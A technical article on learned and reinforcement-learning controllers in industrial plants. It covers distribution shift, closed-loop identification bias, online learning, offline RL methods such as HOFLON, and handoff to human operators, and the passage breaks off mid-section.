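# Learned Controllers in Industrial Plants: Unfamiliar Conditions and the Handoff to Human Operators

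## How a plant is controlled and where a learned controller fits

Process control keeps temperatures, pressures, levels and flows in a refinery, chemical plant or mill near chosen values while the feed, the weather and the equipment change. Most controllers are short formulas with a few constants that an engineer tuned. A learned controller's mapping from measurements to actions comes instead from fitting recorded data, or from trial and error in a simulator. It may perform better on processes too nonlinear or too variable for the short formulas, but a mapping that works in past conditions can fail in new ones, and a human operator may then have to take over a process already in trouble.

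How bad this gets depends a good deal on what surrounds the learned controller, because plants use several kinds of control arranged in layers. A single distillation column shows the arrangement.

### One column and its layers

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Feed enters partway up a tall vessel. At the bottom, steam boils the liquid in a heat exchanger called the reboiler. The vapour rises through a stack of trays to a condenser at the top, which turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid runs back down the column as reflux, and the rest leaves as product. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. Valves on the steam, reflux and product lines are most of what anyone can change from the control room.

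Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control as the active use of such inputs to counteract disturbances, so that the outputs stay close to their desired values, the setpoints. The layer nearest the valves does this with PID controllers, each of which usually ties one measurement to one valve. The loop that holds a tray temperature by moving the steam valve computes

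$$u = u_0 + K_c\left(e + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int e\,dt + \tau_D\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

where $u$ is the valve signal, $u_0$ its starting value and $e$ the setpoint minus the measured temperature. The three terms in the bracket are the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, and $K_c$, $\tau_I$ and $\tau_D$ are the constants an engineer tunes. The accumulated sum matters most for what follows: as long as any error remains, it keeps pushing the valve. This layer responds within seconds. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) puts the share of process control loops that use PID at over 95%, a figure it takes from earlier literature.

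PID loops interfere with one another. More reflux cools the trays, so the temperature loop adds steam, which sends more vapour to the condenser. A supervisory layer handles such interactions on a scale of minutes, in many refineries by model predictive control (MPC). An MPC program uses a model of the column to predict the outputs $y_k$ over the coming steps, and searches for the moves $\Delta u_k$ that minimise

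$$J=\sum_{k}\left[(y_k-y_{s,k})^{T}Q\,(y_k-y_{s,k})+\Delta u_k^{T}R\,\Delta u_k\right]$$

The setpoints are $y_{s,k}$, and the weights $Q$ and $R$ set the balance between tracking them accurately and avoiding abrupt moves. The program carries out only the first move, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Its output usually goes to the PID loops as new setpoints. An economic optimiser above the MPC can recalculate every few hours, but Skogestad notes that industry usually has no such layer and that people often make the decisions above the PID loops by hand. Outside refining and petrochemicals, MPC is less common than readers of the academic literature might expect.

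The layers work together only if they run at different speeds. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each should be 4 to 10 times slower than the one below. If the lower loop responds roughly as $1-e^{-t/\tau}$, it covers 98% of the distance to a new setpoint in four time constants $\tau$, so it has almost finished carrying out one instruction from the upper layer before the next arrives. At a ratio of about 3 or less, the two layers start to work against each other and the plant oscillates. If the process responds more weakly to the valve, the lower loop slows down and the ratio shrinks. A fouled reboiler can therefore cause problems for a supervisory controller even if its code hasn't changed.

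The PID and supervisory layers often both run in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's ordinary control computers and operator screens. The DCS also raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Each alarm means that a person needs to act, so alarms stop being useful in an alarm flood, when more arrive than an operator can act on. The operator watches the column along with other equipment, changes setpoints, and can switch any loop from automatic to manual and set the valve position directly. Handling a problem takes an operator minutes, because they have to notice it, work out what is wrong, and then wait to see whether the correction worked.

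The safety instrumented system is separate from all of this, with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. If pressure in the column passes a fixed limit, it closes the steam supply regardless of what the DCS, the operator or a learned controller is doing. It has to act faster than the hazard can develop. Its only function is to shut the process down, so it does not keep the product on specification or keep the column running through a disturbance, and operators must restart the column after a shutdown.

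### Advising, setting targets, moving valves

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error branch of machine learning, as finding a policy, which is the best mapping from the state of the process to the control action. Like a PID controller, the policy takes in temperatures and flows and outputs an action, but it may be a neural network with many thousands of fitted numbers, where a PID controller has three. On the column, the policy could sit in any of three positions.

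A learned controller can advise the operator by showing a recommendation on the screen, such as a little more reflux, and leaving the decision to them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad on AI in the computers that run physical equipment, lists this kind of decision support among the uses of AI in plants. This arrangement protects the plant only to the extent that the operator is willing to reject a recommendation, and that willingness is hard to keep up after months of good advice.

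A learned controller can take the place of MPC and set targets for the PID loops. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses a real installation of this type, by Lademann and colleagues. The learned controller either turns each energy converter off or runs it at one of two preset temperature setpoints. Having only these three options makes operation steadier but gives up some of the possible savings. Another design leaves the setpoints alone and has the learning program adjust the PID controller itself. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) has a learning agent search for good operating parameters in a simulated benchmark, and a plain PID controller then applies them. Bloor and colleagues find that many projects at this level augment the PID controller instead of replacing it.

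A learned controller can also move the valves itself. Electronic Design's *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), a trade-magazine overview, calls this "rarely acceptable" in safety-critical plants, though a learned controller has run a distillation column at the Japanese company ENEOS Materials.

The learned controller's position determines how quickly a bad output reaches the process and what remains in control when someone switches it off. If it was setting targets, the PID loops keep holding the last ones, and the operator has some time to judge whether those targets were sensible. If it was moving the steam valve, something else has to take over the valve at once. Restricting the learned controller to targets gives only limited protection, because a PID loop will drive the column to a bad setpoint just as it would to a good one.

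### Three ways for conditions to shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained on and those in which it runs. The training envelope is the range of states and actions that the training data cover well. Outside this range, a learned controller still produces an output, but the training data don't support it. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual distinction that a model built from physics may hold beyond the conditions used to calibrate it, while a model built purely from data may not hold far beyond its training conditions.

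Bloor and colleagues write the behaviour of a plant as

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,d_t)$$

The plant's behaviour $f$ determines the next state $x_{t+1}$ from the present state $x_t$, the control action $u_t$ and the disturbances $d_t$. Shift can enter through $d$, $f$ or $u$, and these cases are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

**Inputs outside the recorded range.** The plant is unchanged, but the disturbance $d$ takes a value that is not in the records. For example, a refinery buys a heavier crude oil, and the feed to the column has a composition the controller was never trained on. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, describes an Australian sugar mill where different varieties of cane slip differently between the rollers. The engineers needed more than twelve hours of data to see the full range of disturbances from the varieties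 already in use, and a variety introduced the next season could cause disturbances outside that range.

**Changed plant behaviour.** Here $f$ itself changes, for example because deposits foul the reboiler, an upstream catalyst loses activity, or a maintenance crew bypasses a heat exchanger. Each temperature and flow may still lie within its historical range, even though the same steam valve opening now delivers less heat. A monitor that checks each measurement separately against its past limits can miss this, because the change is in the relation between measurements.

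**Shift caused by the controller's own actions.** A new controller chooses a different $u$ from the old one, so it takes the plant to states that the old one seldom visited, even without any outside event. This shift was hard to overcome at the sugar mill, where two simple loops (PID without the rate-of-change term) had run for years, one regulating the level of cane in the feed chute and the other the torque on the rollers. To design a faster controller, the engineers left those loops running, added large test signals (30% of full scale on the mill speed, 20% on the flap that meters the cane), fitted a linear model to the results and computed a new controller from it. Its performance was, in Bitmead's words, "disappointingly poor". The model fitted only at the very low frequencies where the old loops had been active, although the test signals had covered higher ones. A redesign from the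 same model also failed its trial. The engineers got a controller they could keep only after repeating the tests with the replacement controller in the loop and fitting a new model to those data.

The mill's controller was a classical one, computed from a fitted model without a neural network. This makes the example more worrying for learned controllers, because the engineers knew the plant and chose their experiments, yet still needed several rounds. A program that learns from the plant's existing records has neither advantage.

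In practice, changes in the feed, the equipment, and the controller's actions are linked. A heavier feed can foul the reboiler, and a learned controller that compensates with more steam can then push the column into new operating conditions.

### Why plant records are narrow

A plant's archive, called the historian, seems to offer plenty of training data. According to *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025), it typically holds a loop's measurement, setpoint, controller output and mode (automatic or manual) over long periods. At one reading a minute, five years come to about 2.6 million rows.

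Most of those rows record nearly the same conditions. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that most chemical processes run at or near a steady state. The control system exists to hold them there, and the better it works, the less the archive contains about other conditions. If the loop keeps a tray's temperature within one degree of its setpoint, five years of data show almost nothing about how the column behaves ten degrees away.

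Few operators will let engineers solve this by disturbing the plant on purpose, as the sugar engineers did. On the compressors in the 2025 tuning study, engineers usually can't take the controller out of the loop for tests because the machine is a bottleneck, and strong test signals risk reversing the flow through it. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats scarce data as the normal case and starts from a single run under a conventional controller. The measurements from that run cover the possible states sparsely, and the controller and the plant's dynamics determine which states they cover. Detailed simulators could fill the gaps, but real plants often lack them, according to the same paper.

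A learned controller would most need records of upsets and start-ups, but a plant has few of them because each upset or start-up means lost production. These events also differ in kind from steady running. *HOFLON* (2025), a study of learning such transitions from past logs, explains that a start-up has a definite beginning and end and needs its own control strategy. Upsets are messier because operators put loops in manual partway through, so the log mixes several people's decisions with the controller's. If the safety system shuts the column down, the record of how it behaves near the limit ends there.

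### Three forms of handoff

A handoff is the transfer of control from an automatic system to a human operator. Sometimes responsibility passes at a clear moment, as guidance and manuals tend to describe.

In an announced transfer, the operator has warning, either because an engineer plans to take the learned controller out of service or because a monitor shows the column drifting away from familiar conditions. The operator can then study the trends and take over the loops one at a time. In well-designed systems the transfer is bumpless, meaning that manual control starts from the present valve position, so the valve does not jump and jolt the column. The operator still has to work out why, for example, the steam valve is at 70% when it normally sits at 50%.

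In an abrupt disconnection, the learned controller drops out because a sensor fails, a network link breaks or a built-in limit trips. The operator learns of it from an alarm, probably among others, since whatever caused the dropout is often upsetting the column too. CISA asks for failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or to manual control. The choice matters because a PID loop that can take over the valve gives the operator time to diagnose the problem, which they would otherwise have to do while adjusting the valve by hand.

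The last form has no moment of transfer. The controller stays switched on, but the valve has reached the limit of its travel. Suppose that deposits build up slowly in the reboiler. As the tray temperature starts to fall, the PID loop opens the steam valve further, and for weeks the temperature trend looks fine because the extra steam masks the effect of the deposits. Then the valve reaches 100%, or "saturates". The screen still shows the loop in automatic, but if a slug of cold feed arrives, the controller can't add steam to stop the temperature from falling. Unless the designer has added protection against "windup", the accumulated error in the PID formula also keeps growing, and the valve will stay wide open long after the column has recovered and begun to overheat.

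Skogestad makes the supervisory layer responsible for keeping the valves below it away from their limits, and advises engineers to use a valve that may saturate only for a variable that the plant can stop controlling. A learned controller that replaces MPC in that layer takes on the same responsibility, even if its training objective doesn't include it. In that case, the controller may keep raising the temperature setpoint of a loop whose steam valve is already fully open. An operator who eventually notices and switches to manual gets no more steam, and has to find another remedy, such as cutting the feed.

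## What goes wrong when a controller learns from a plant already under control

Plant records are narrow, and they can also mislead about the conditions they do cover, because somebody or something was controlling the plant while the historian recorded it. Take the distillation column again, and suppose that its tray temperature follows

$$T = 2u + d$$

where $T$ is the deviation from the setpoint in degrees, $u$ is extra steam in some convenient unit, and $d$ is the effect of a change in feed temperature that no sensor records. Each unit of steam warms the tray by two degrees. For years the operators have followed $u=-0.4d$, which means less steam when the feed is warm and more when it is cold. Then $d=-2.5u$, and substituting this gives

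$$T = 2u - 2.5u = -0.5u$$

Every row in the historian fits this equation. When the feed was cold, the operators raised the steam, but not quite enough, so the tray was also slightly cold. Fitting a line to the recorded steam and temperature gives a slope of −0.5, as if steam cooled the column. Checking the model on records held back from training won't reveal the mistake, because those records fit the same line.

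A controller built on this slope may pass its tests and then take over when the tray is one degree too hot. It adds two units of steam because its model predicts that this will remove the excess. The steam instead heats the tray by four degrees, leaving it five degrees too hot. The controller then adds ten more units, and the tray reaches 25 degrees above its setpoint. The error grows fivefold with each correction until the steam valve is fully open or the safety system shuts the column down. An operator who takes over partway through has to deal with a badly overheated column.

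This can happen even if the operators knew nothing about the feed. If they had responded only to the temperature, with $u=-2T$, the equation for the column would give $T=0.2d$ and $u=-0.4d$, exactly as before. The fitted slope of −0.5 is then the inverse of the operators' rule, $1/(-2)$, rather than the column's response. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives the general result that, when the noise is large compared with any deliberate test signal, the model estimated in closed loop (with the feedback active) approaches the negative inverse of the controller.

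Real columns are usually easier to identify than this. Steam takes minutes to act, so a program that models both the delay and the disturbance correctly can use the timing to separate the steam's effect from the disturbance's. But Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, point out that if the disturbance model is wrong, direct fitting can fail to recover the true plant even with infinite data.

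### Recovering the true effect of steam

A deliberate test signal can help if the engineers use it properly. Suppose they add known random moves $r$ to the steam, so that $u=-2T+r$ and the column follows $T=0.4r+0.2d$. Fitting temperature against total steam $u$ still gives the wrong slope. If $r$ varies as much as $d$, the fitted slope is zero, as if steam had no effect. If $r$ varies five times as much, the slope is about 1.66, which at least has the right sign.

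Fitting temperature against $r$ alone works better, because the random moves are unrelated to the feed. The fit gives 0.4, the effect of a test move after the operators have partly cancelled it. If the operators' rule is known, solving $G/(1+2G)=0.4$ gives the true effect of steam, $G=2$.

Meroi and colleagues extend this method to neural networks. Their network learns how the controlled plant responds to the test signal. Connecting a copy of the known controller around the network then converts this response into a model of the plant. This construction guarantees that the original controller would stabilise the model. For nonlinear plants, some bias remains, roughly proportional to the square of the noise. They tested the method in simulations of an artificial unstable system and a small robot, not on an industrial plant.

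The data in an ordinary plant historian often don't meet the method's requirements. Setpoint changes can stand in for test moves, as long as nobody made them in response to the disturbance. The method also requires a known controller, which is plausible for a PID loop in automatic but much less so for an operator working in manual, whose rule may differ from one shift to the next.

### What deployment adds

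Bias in the data is the first of three errors that Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, distinguishes. Lippi works at the Swedish company Calejo Hybrid Intelligence, and his examples come from walking robots and exoskeletons (powered frames worn on the body), but the analysis applies to any feedback loop. He writes the plant as

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)+w_k$$

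with state $x_k$, action $u_k$ and unmeasured disturbance $w_k$. The learned controller is a network $g(x,\theta)$ whose fitted numbers $\theta$ minimise a cost $L$, averaged over the states $\mathcal{D}_{off}$ in the records:

$$\theta_{off}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{off}}\left[L(x,g(x,\theta))\right]$$

The **identification error** is the distance between $\theta_{off}$ and the best parameters for the plant without feedback. It arises because the recorded actions correlate with $w$, as the steam did with the feed.

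The **action error** appears when the network starts to act and, like the new controller at the sugar mill, takes the plant to states outside $\mathcal{D}_{off}$. If $\theta^*$ is the best set of parameters for the new conditions and $\tilde\theta=\theta_{off}-\theta^*$, the plant settles away from its ideal path by about

$$\Delta x\approx(I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\tilde\theta$$

Here $\Lambda\tilde\theta$ is the push that the wrong parameters give the plant at each step, and $\Phi$ describes how much of a deviation survives to the next step. Suppose the push is 0.1 degrees. If 80% of a deviation survives each step, the tray settles half a degree off. If 98% survives, it settles five degrees off. The same fitting error therefore does ten times as much damage on a sluggish process. Near the ideal operating point the cost is flat, so the penalty depends on its curvature $H$:

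$$E_A\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x^{T}H\,\Delta x$$

Ten times the deviation then costs a hundred times as much.

Deployment causes a shift almost by definition, since parameters that are wrong in a way the plant responds to will move the plant. Lippi presents the formula as proof of this shift, but its contribution is the amplification. The formula is valid only near one operating point, while some stabilising controller keeps deviations from growing. It can't be used to predict whether the plant will settle far from that point, where there are no training data. Offline reinforcement learning adds another hazard because it tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the records.

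Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, also list the change from the data-collecting controller to the learned one as a source of distribution shift, though they think errors in the plant model may be a bigger source. They leave the learned controller unchanged and add fast corrective feedback. They prove a bound on how far the real system's distribution of states can stray from the one predicted by the nominal model, the designers' best description of the plant. This would keep the learned controller near familiar conditions, at least in plants that meet the proof's assumptions.

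Lippi instead lets the parameters change during operation. This introduces the **tracking error**,

$$\tilde\theta_k=\theta_k-\theta_k^*$$

where both terms now carry a time index. The best parameters depend on the state of the plant, and the state depends on what the controller does, so the target keeps moving and the learner can at best stay close behind it. Fouling and changes of feed move the target as well.

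### Why steady operation starves the learner

In the steam example, better operators would have left records less useful for estimating the effect of steam. If they had compensated perfectly, with $u=-0.5d$, the temperature would have stayed constant while the steam varied, and the fitted slope would have been zero. If the feed had also stayed constant, neither steam nor temperature would have changed, and any slope would have fit the data.

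Lippi calls this the "identifiability trap". A learner needs persistent excitation, which means movement varied enough to separate the effects of different causes. The existing controller is designed to remove that movement, and test moves that restore it reduce product quality.

Smaller test moves over a longer period are only a partial solution, because the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the signal's size. Test moves a tenth as large need about a hundred times as much data, and the reboiler may foul enough during such a long test to change the result. Anyone who wants a learned controller to adapt has to decide how much off-specification product or risk to accept in exchange for the information.

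### The oscillator experiment

Lippi tests his account on a simulated exoskeleton joint, which he models as a Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a spring that stiffens as it moves. His version has a single state variable, the joint angle $x$ in radians:

$$x_{k+1}=1.05x_k+0.15x_k^3+u_k+w_k$$

Without control, a small deviation grows by 5% per step, and the cubic term makes larger ones grow faster. The noise $w_k$ has a standard deviation of 0.025, and the simulation stops the joint at 5 radians in either direction. A conventional controller with a proportional term (gain 0.60) and a rate-of-change term (gain 0.25) runs throughout. The neural network, with one hidden layer of eight units, adds a correction to the conventional controller's output.

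In the calibration phase, the conventional controller follows a small sine wave of amplitude 0.3 for 150 samples, and the network trains on what that controller does not account for. At 0.3 radians the cubic term is only about 0.004, well below the noise, but at one radian it is 0.15, six times the noise. The calibration data therefore contain almost no trace of the force that matters most later. In the deployment phase, the frozen network has to help follow a much larger wave. In the last phase, the network keeps learning, making one small update per sample. The size of the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, is capped at 0.5.

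Over 100 runs with different noise, the frozen network's runs diverged 64 times. Lippi reports average errors for the other 36:

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.2037 |
| With frozen network | 0.1218 |
| With network learning online | 0.0044 |
| Learning too slowly (rate 0.01) | 0.7096 |
| Learning too fast (rate 0.50, no cap) | 19.3110 |

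The frozen network beat the conventional controller in the runs that stayed stable, but it failed in almost two thirds of all runs. An engineer who looked only at completed trials would have approved it. The impressive figure for online learning has the same selection problem because it covers only the noise sequences on which the frozen network stayed stable, so it doesn't show how the adaptive version would have done on the other 64.

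So many runs failed because the conventional controller can't bring the joint back once the frozen network pushes it too far. With these constants and a setpoint of zero, the controller's pull and the joint's own push cancel at about 1.9 radians, and beyond that angle the controller offers no protection.

The experiment supports some of Lippi's claims better than others. It hardly tests the identification error, because his proxy for the bias came out at only 0.041. The proxy compares the network's correlation with the noisy control signal to its correlation with the clean reference. The action error is also hard to isolate, because the reference wave gets much larger at the same time as the network starts to act. A network trained at 0.3 radians would have no training data on large angles even if its own actions had no effect on where the joint went. Running the frozen network on the original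 small wave would have separated the two causes.

Lippi also fitted a model with Dual Input-Output Parameterization, a method that removes the identification bias, and then froze it. The frozen model's error was 0.2122, about the same as with no network, so removing the bias alone didn't solve the problem. A classical adaptive controller, which adjusts a few parameters under rules with a stability proof, had an error of 0.0062, close to the learning network's 0.0044. The experiment therefore supports adaptation more than it supports neural networks.

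All of this comes from one author at a company, Lippi, who simulated a single variable and leaves hardware trials to future work. A distillation column has many interacting variables and delays of minutes, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to it. But a frozen correction could plausibly also push a column out of the range where its backup works.

### Learning slowly while running

The remedy Lippi proposes is to keep updating the parameters, but slowly compared with the plant. Each update moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the cost:

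$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\Gamma\nabla\bar L(\theta_k)$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ sets the learning rates, and $\bar L$ is the cost once the plant has settled. Lippi shows that the cost falls at every update if the largest learning rate is below $2/L_\theta$, where $L_\theta$ is the greatest curvature of the cost. For example, with a single parameter and a curvature of 4, the limit is 0.5. A rate of 0.1 shrinks the parameter's error by 40% at each update. At 0.5 the error flips sign without shrinking, and at 0.6 it grows by 40% each time.

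The proof requires a stabilising inner controller because $\bar L$ is defined only if the plant settles under any fixed set of parameters. If the learner changes its parameters before the effect of the last change has died out, it will attribute the leftover movement to the new parameters and correct in the wrong direction. Skogestad's control layers have to run at different speeds for the same reason, and learning is one more slow layer on top of them. The inner controller also has to handle sudden disturbances, such as a slug of cold feed, because a learner slow enough to be safe is too slow to respond to them.

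Neither condition is easy to check. Lippi says that computing $L_\theta$ during operation is intractable, and treats the cap on the gradient as a rule of thumb. When he removed the cap and used the fast learning rate, the mean squared error was 19.3, a typical miss of 4.4 radians on a joint that can only move 5 radians from centre. On a plant, the equivalent would be valves swinging from one end of their travel to the other. Learning too slowly also produced large errors, on average more than three times those of the conventional controller alone.

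Even at a good learning speed, a network that learns from the latest sample fits current conditions and overwrites what it had learned about others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lippi considers this harmless for a joint repeating the same motion and suggests replaying stored data where conditions switch abruptly. The problem is much worse for a column that runs steadily for eight months before a feed change, because its controller may by then have lost what it had learned about the other feed.

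Online learning also has the steam problem. Its data come from a plant under control, so a program that keeps refitting the effect of steam can drift towards the wrong slope while the column is running. Like a PID loop, it can also hide a fouling reboiler until the valve has no travel left.

### A heating network whose demand changes

In *Learning, fast and slow*, Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini (2025) study a larger process and deal with forgetting by keeping old models instead of overwriting them. They simulate a district heating network, in which a central station sends hot water to five groups of consumers. They train a neural network on a week of data, sampled every five minutes, to predict 17 temperatures and flows from the supply temperature and the five heat demands.

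The model's fit was 71.2% (100% is a perfect match) when demand ranged from 100 to 300 kW, as in training. It dropped to 26.3% when the range rose to 150 to 350 kW, as it might between summer and winter. The two ranges mostly overlap, so a fairly modest shift made the model nearly useless.

Their program looks for such shifts with two checks. It first tests whether the prediction errors have become abnormal. If they have, it measures how far the current inputs $u$ lie from each model's training data:

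$$T^2=(u-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ their covariance, so that the distance takes account of how the inputs normally vary together. Unfamiliar inputs lead the program to train another model and add it to the collection. At each moment it weights the models by how close their training data are to the present inputs, unlike methods that look at how far the models disagree. A separate fast component, trained on at most the last four hours, then corrects the remaining error.

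On a two-day test that covered both demand ranges, the weighted pair of models scored 69.5%, or 92.9% with the fast correction added. A single network trained on both weeks scored 42.1%, so pooling the data did not help here. The fast component alone, which predicted the outputs directly from a sliding window of recent data, scored 67.8%.

The 92.9% somewhat overstates how much the method would help a controller. The fast component predicts the error five minutes ahead from the errors just measured, and a persistent error is easy to predict over so short a time. A controller that plans hours ahead would gain less. Boca de Giuli and colleagues also test the predictions without using them in a closed-loop controller, and they assume that sensors measure every disturbance, which isn't true of the steam example, where the feed temperature is hidden. To get informative data, they varied the supply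 temperature in a simulator across its full operating range for a week. Customers on a real network would notice such changes.

If the errors become abnormal while the inputs still look familiar, the program treats the process itself as changed, discards all its models and starts again. This is a sensible response to a replaced pump or a badly fouled exchanger, but it leaves the program with no reliable model just after the change. Something else has to run the plant until the program has collected enough new data.

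## Learning start-ups, grade changes and cooling from past logs

The heating-network program trained each of its models on a week of data. Start-ups often take less than a week, so a controller for them has to learn from earlier start-ups. The same applies to grade changes, in which a plant switches from one product specification to another and makes off-specification material until it gets there. *HOFLON*, by Alex Durkin, Jasper Stolte and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London and Shell, is motivated by the retirement of the few expert operators whom plants have long relied on to run these transitions by hand. Much of what those operators know is hard to write down, but the plant's data historian still holds records of their past runs.

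Offline reinforcement learning uses past logs to train a controller that is meant to do better than whoever produced them. However, the standard method tends to favour actions that nobody has tried.

### How the learner comes to prefer untried actions

Each row of the log contains a state $s$ (temperatures, concentrations), the action $a$ that an operator or controller took, a reward $r$, and the next state $s'$. The reward is a score that engineers define. It might rise as the process approaches its setpoints and fall when an actuator moves abruptly.

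The program uses these rows to learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value used in HOFLON, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

The program starts with a poor guess at $Q$ and goes through the log many times. For each row it computes a target,

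$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards it. The target is the reward in the log plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Repeating this carries information backwards, so that an early action gets credit for good results hours later.

The problem comes from taking the maximum of estimated values. Suppose a reactor is slightly too warm and the controller can set its cooling jacket to 340, 330 or 320 K. All three settings have a true value of 10, but the operators only ever used 340 K. The program estimates 10 for that setting, where it has data, and extrapolates to 7 for 330 K and 15 for 320 K. The learned controller will therefore choose 320 K, and the program will value the whole situation at 15 instead of 10.

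This error of 5 spreads to earlier states. If the step before has a reward of 1, its true value is $1+0.9\times10=10$, but its target is $1+0.9\times15=14.5$, an error of 4.5. The step before that has an error of 4.05, and the error keeps shrinking by the same factor at each earlier step. If the maximum adds a new error of 5 at every step, however, the total approaches $5/(1-0.9)=50$, five times the true value of any of the actions.

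Random errors are enough to cause this, even if the estimates aren't too high on average, because taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high. A program that could experiment on the reactor would try 320 K, receive 10 and correct its estimate of 15. Offline training can't make that correction because the logs contain no rows at 320 K. The held-out rows are also all at 340 K, so testing on them doesn't reveal the error either.

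Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the baseline in the HOFLON experiments, avoids the problem by evaluating only actions that appear in the log. It replaces the maximum with an optimistic average of recorded outcomes, called an expectile. Suppose the actions recorded in some state led to values of 4 and 10 equally often. Their ordinary average is 7. An expectile with $\tau=0.9$ weights outcomes above the estimate nine times as heavily as those below it, which gives 9.4. Raising $\tau$ brings the figure closer to 10 but never above it. IQL then trains a controller to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than usual.

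### HOFLON's penalties

HOFLON removes the maximum from training in a simpler way. A start-up has an end, so the log already shows how much reward followed each action. The program adds up the discounted rewards over the $H$ remaining steps,

$$G_k=\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_{k+j}$$

and fits $\hat Q(s,a)$ to predict $G_k$ by ordinary regression. No estimate feeds into another, so errors can't travel back through the run. In exchange, $\hat Q$ has a different meaning. It predicts how the run continues under the old controller, and an action gets credit for whatever that controller did next.

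The maximum returns when the controller runs, because it still has to choose an action. At every step a search program solves

$$a_k^*=\arg\max_a\left[\hat Q(s_k,a)-\lambda_1\phi(s_k,a)-\lambda_2\lVert a-a_{k-1}\rVert^2\right]$$

where the second term penalises combinations of state and action that are unlike the log, and the third penalises large changes from the previous action. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. On a laptop the search took about a quarter of a second, which is negligible when the controller acts every half-hour.

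The penalty $\phi$ is the squared reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. For the reactor, the network compresses 11 numbers (nine describing the state and two the action) into four, so it has to rely on how the numbers vary together in the log. If a high feed of reaction initiator always went with a cold jacket in the log, the network will reconstruct a high feed with a hot jacket badly, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

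Both extra terms are penalties, so a high enough $\hat Q$ can outweigh them. If $\lambda_1\phi$ lowers the score of the 320 K setting from 15 to 9, the controller stays at 340 K. If it lowers the score only to 12, the controller still chooses 320 K. The only hard limits are the ends of each actuator's range.

The autoencoder also measures familiarity, not safety. The reactor log includes runs that come close to unsafe conditions, and $\phi$ treats these as normal. Only $\hat Q$ can steer the controller away from them, so the reward must reflect the danger adequately.

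### The reactor and the paper machine

The researchers tested HOFLON on two simulated plants. The first is a one-cubic-metre reactor that makes polymer in a heat-releasing reaction. The controller sets the initiator feed and the jacket temperature to raise the polymer concentration from 0 to 100 kg per cubic metre while holding the reactor near 350 K and preventing runaway heating. The second is a paper machine changing from a sheet of 64 grams per square metre with 7% mineral content to one of 102 grams with 17%, at constant moisture. The controller sets the flows of pulp and filler, the steam pressure and the machine speed.

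Although the paper presents the method as a way to preserve operators' expertise, neither log contains a decision by an operator. Simulated PI controllers (PID without the rate-of-change term) produced 100 runs on each plant, with constants varied at random so that some runs went well and others were sluggish or oscillated. The reactor log has 20,000 half-hour rows. The PI controllers acted only on quantities the log records, whereas a human operator might act on something it misses, such as a phone call from an upstream unit, which would bring back the bias from the steam example.

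Over 100 new runs on each plant, HOFLON earned more reward on average than both IQL and the PI controllers. Its average also exceeded the best single run in the log, so staying near past data didn't limit it to copying past runs. It could combine a good opening from one run with a good finish from another. On the reactor, HOFLON tracked both setpoints most closely, while IQL did worse than the PI controllers it had learned from. On the paper machine, HOFLON tracked mineral content and moisture better than before but held the sheet's weight somewhat less accurately, which the researchers attribute to their choice of weightings.

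These tests used the same operating conditions, starting states and measurement noise as the training data. They show that, at least in simulation, HOFLON can change how a plant runs without being misled by its own value estimates. They don't show how it would perform with a new feedstock or a fouled jacket. The paper machine is an especially mild test because its model is linear. A given change in steam has the same effect inside and outside the training envelope, so a controller that leaves the envelope doesn't encounter new plant behaviour.

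*HOFLON* acknowledges that the penalty reduces the risk of exploiting errors but does not eliminate it. It proposes a sensible next step: running the controller in shadow mode on a real plant, where it would log the moves it would have made while the existing system stays in charge. Engineers could then look for suggestions far from normal practice, though how large a difference should count as too far remains an open question.

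### Two other ways to restrict the action

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, leave the trained controller alone and adjust each action before it reaches the plant. They train a second network to predict a cost $\hat c(s,a)$, the combined distance of concentration and temperature from their setpoints. Its design guarantees that, for any given state, the cost is a convex function of the action. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill leads towards the lowest point and can't end in a false dip. The correction is one small step downhill:

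$$a\leftarrow a-\eta\nabla_a\hat c(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

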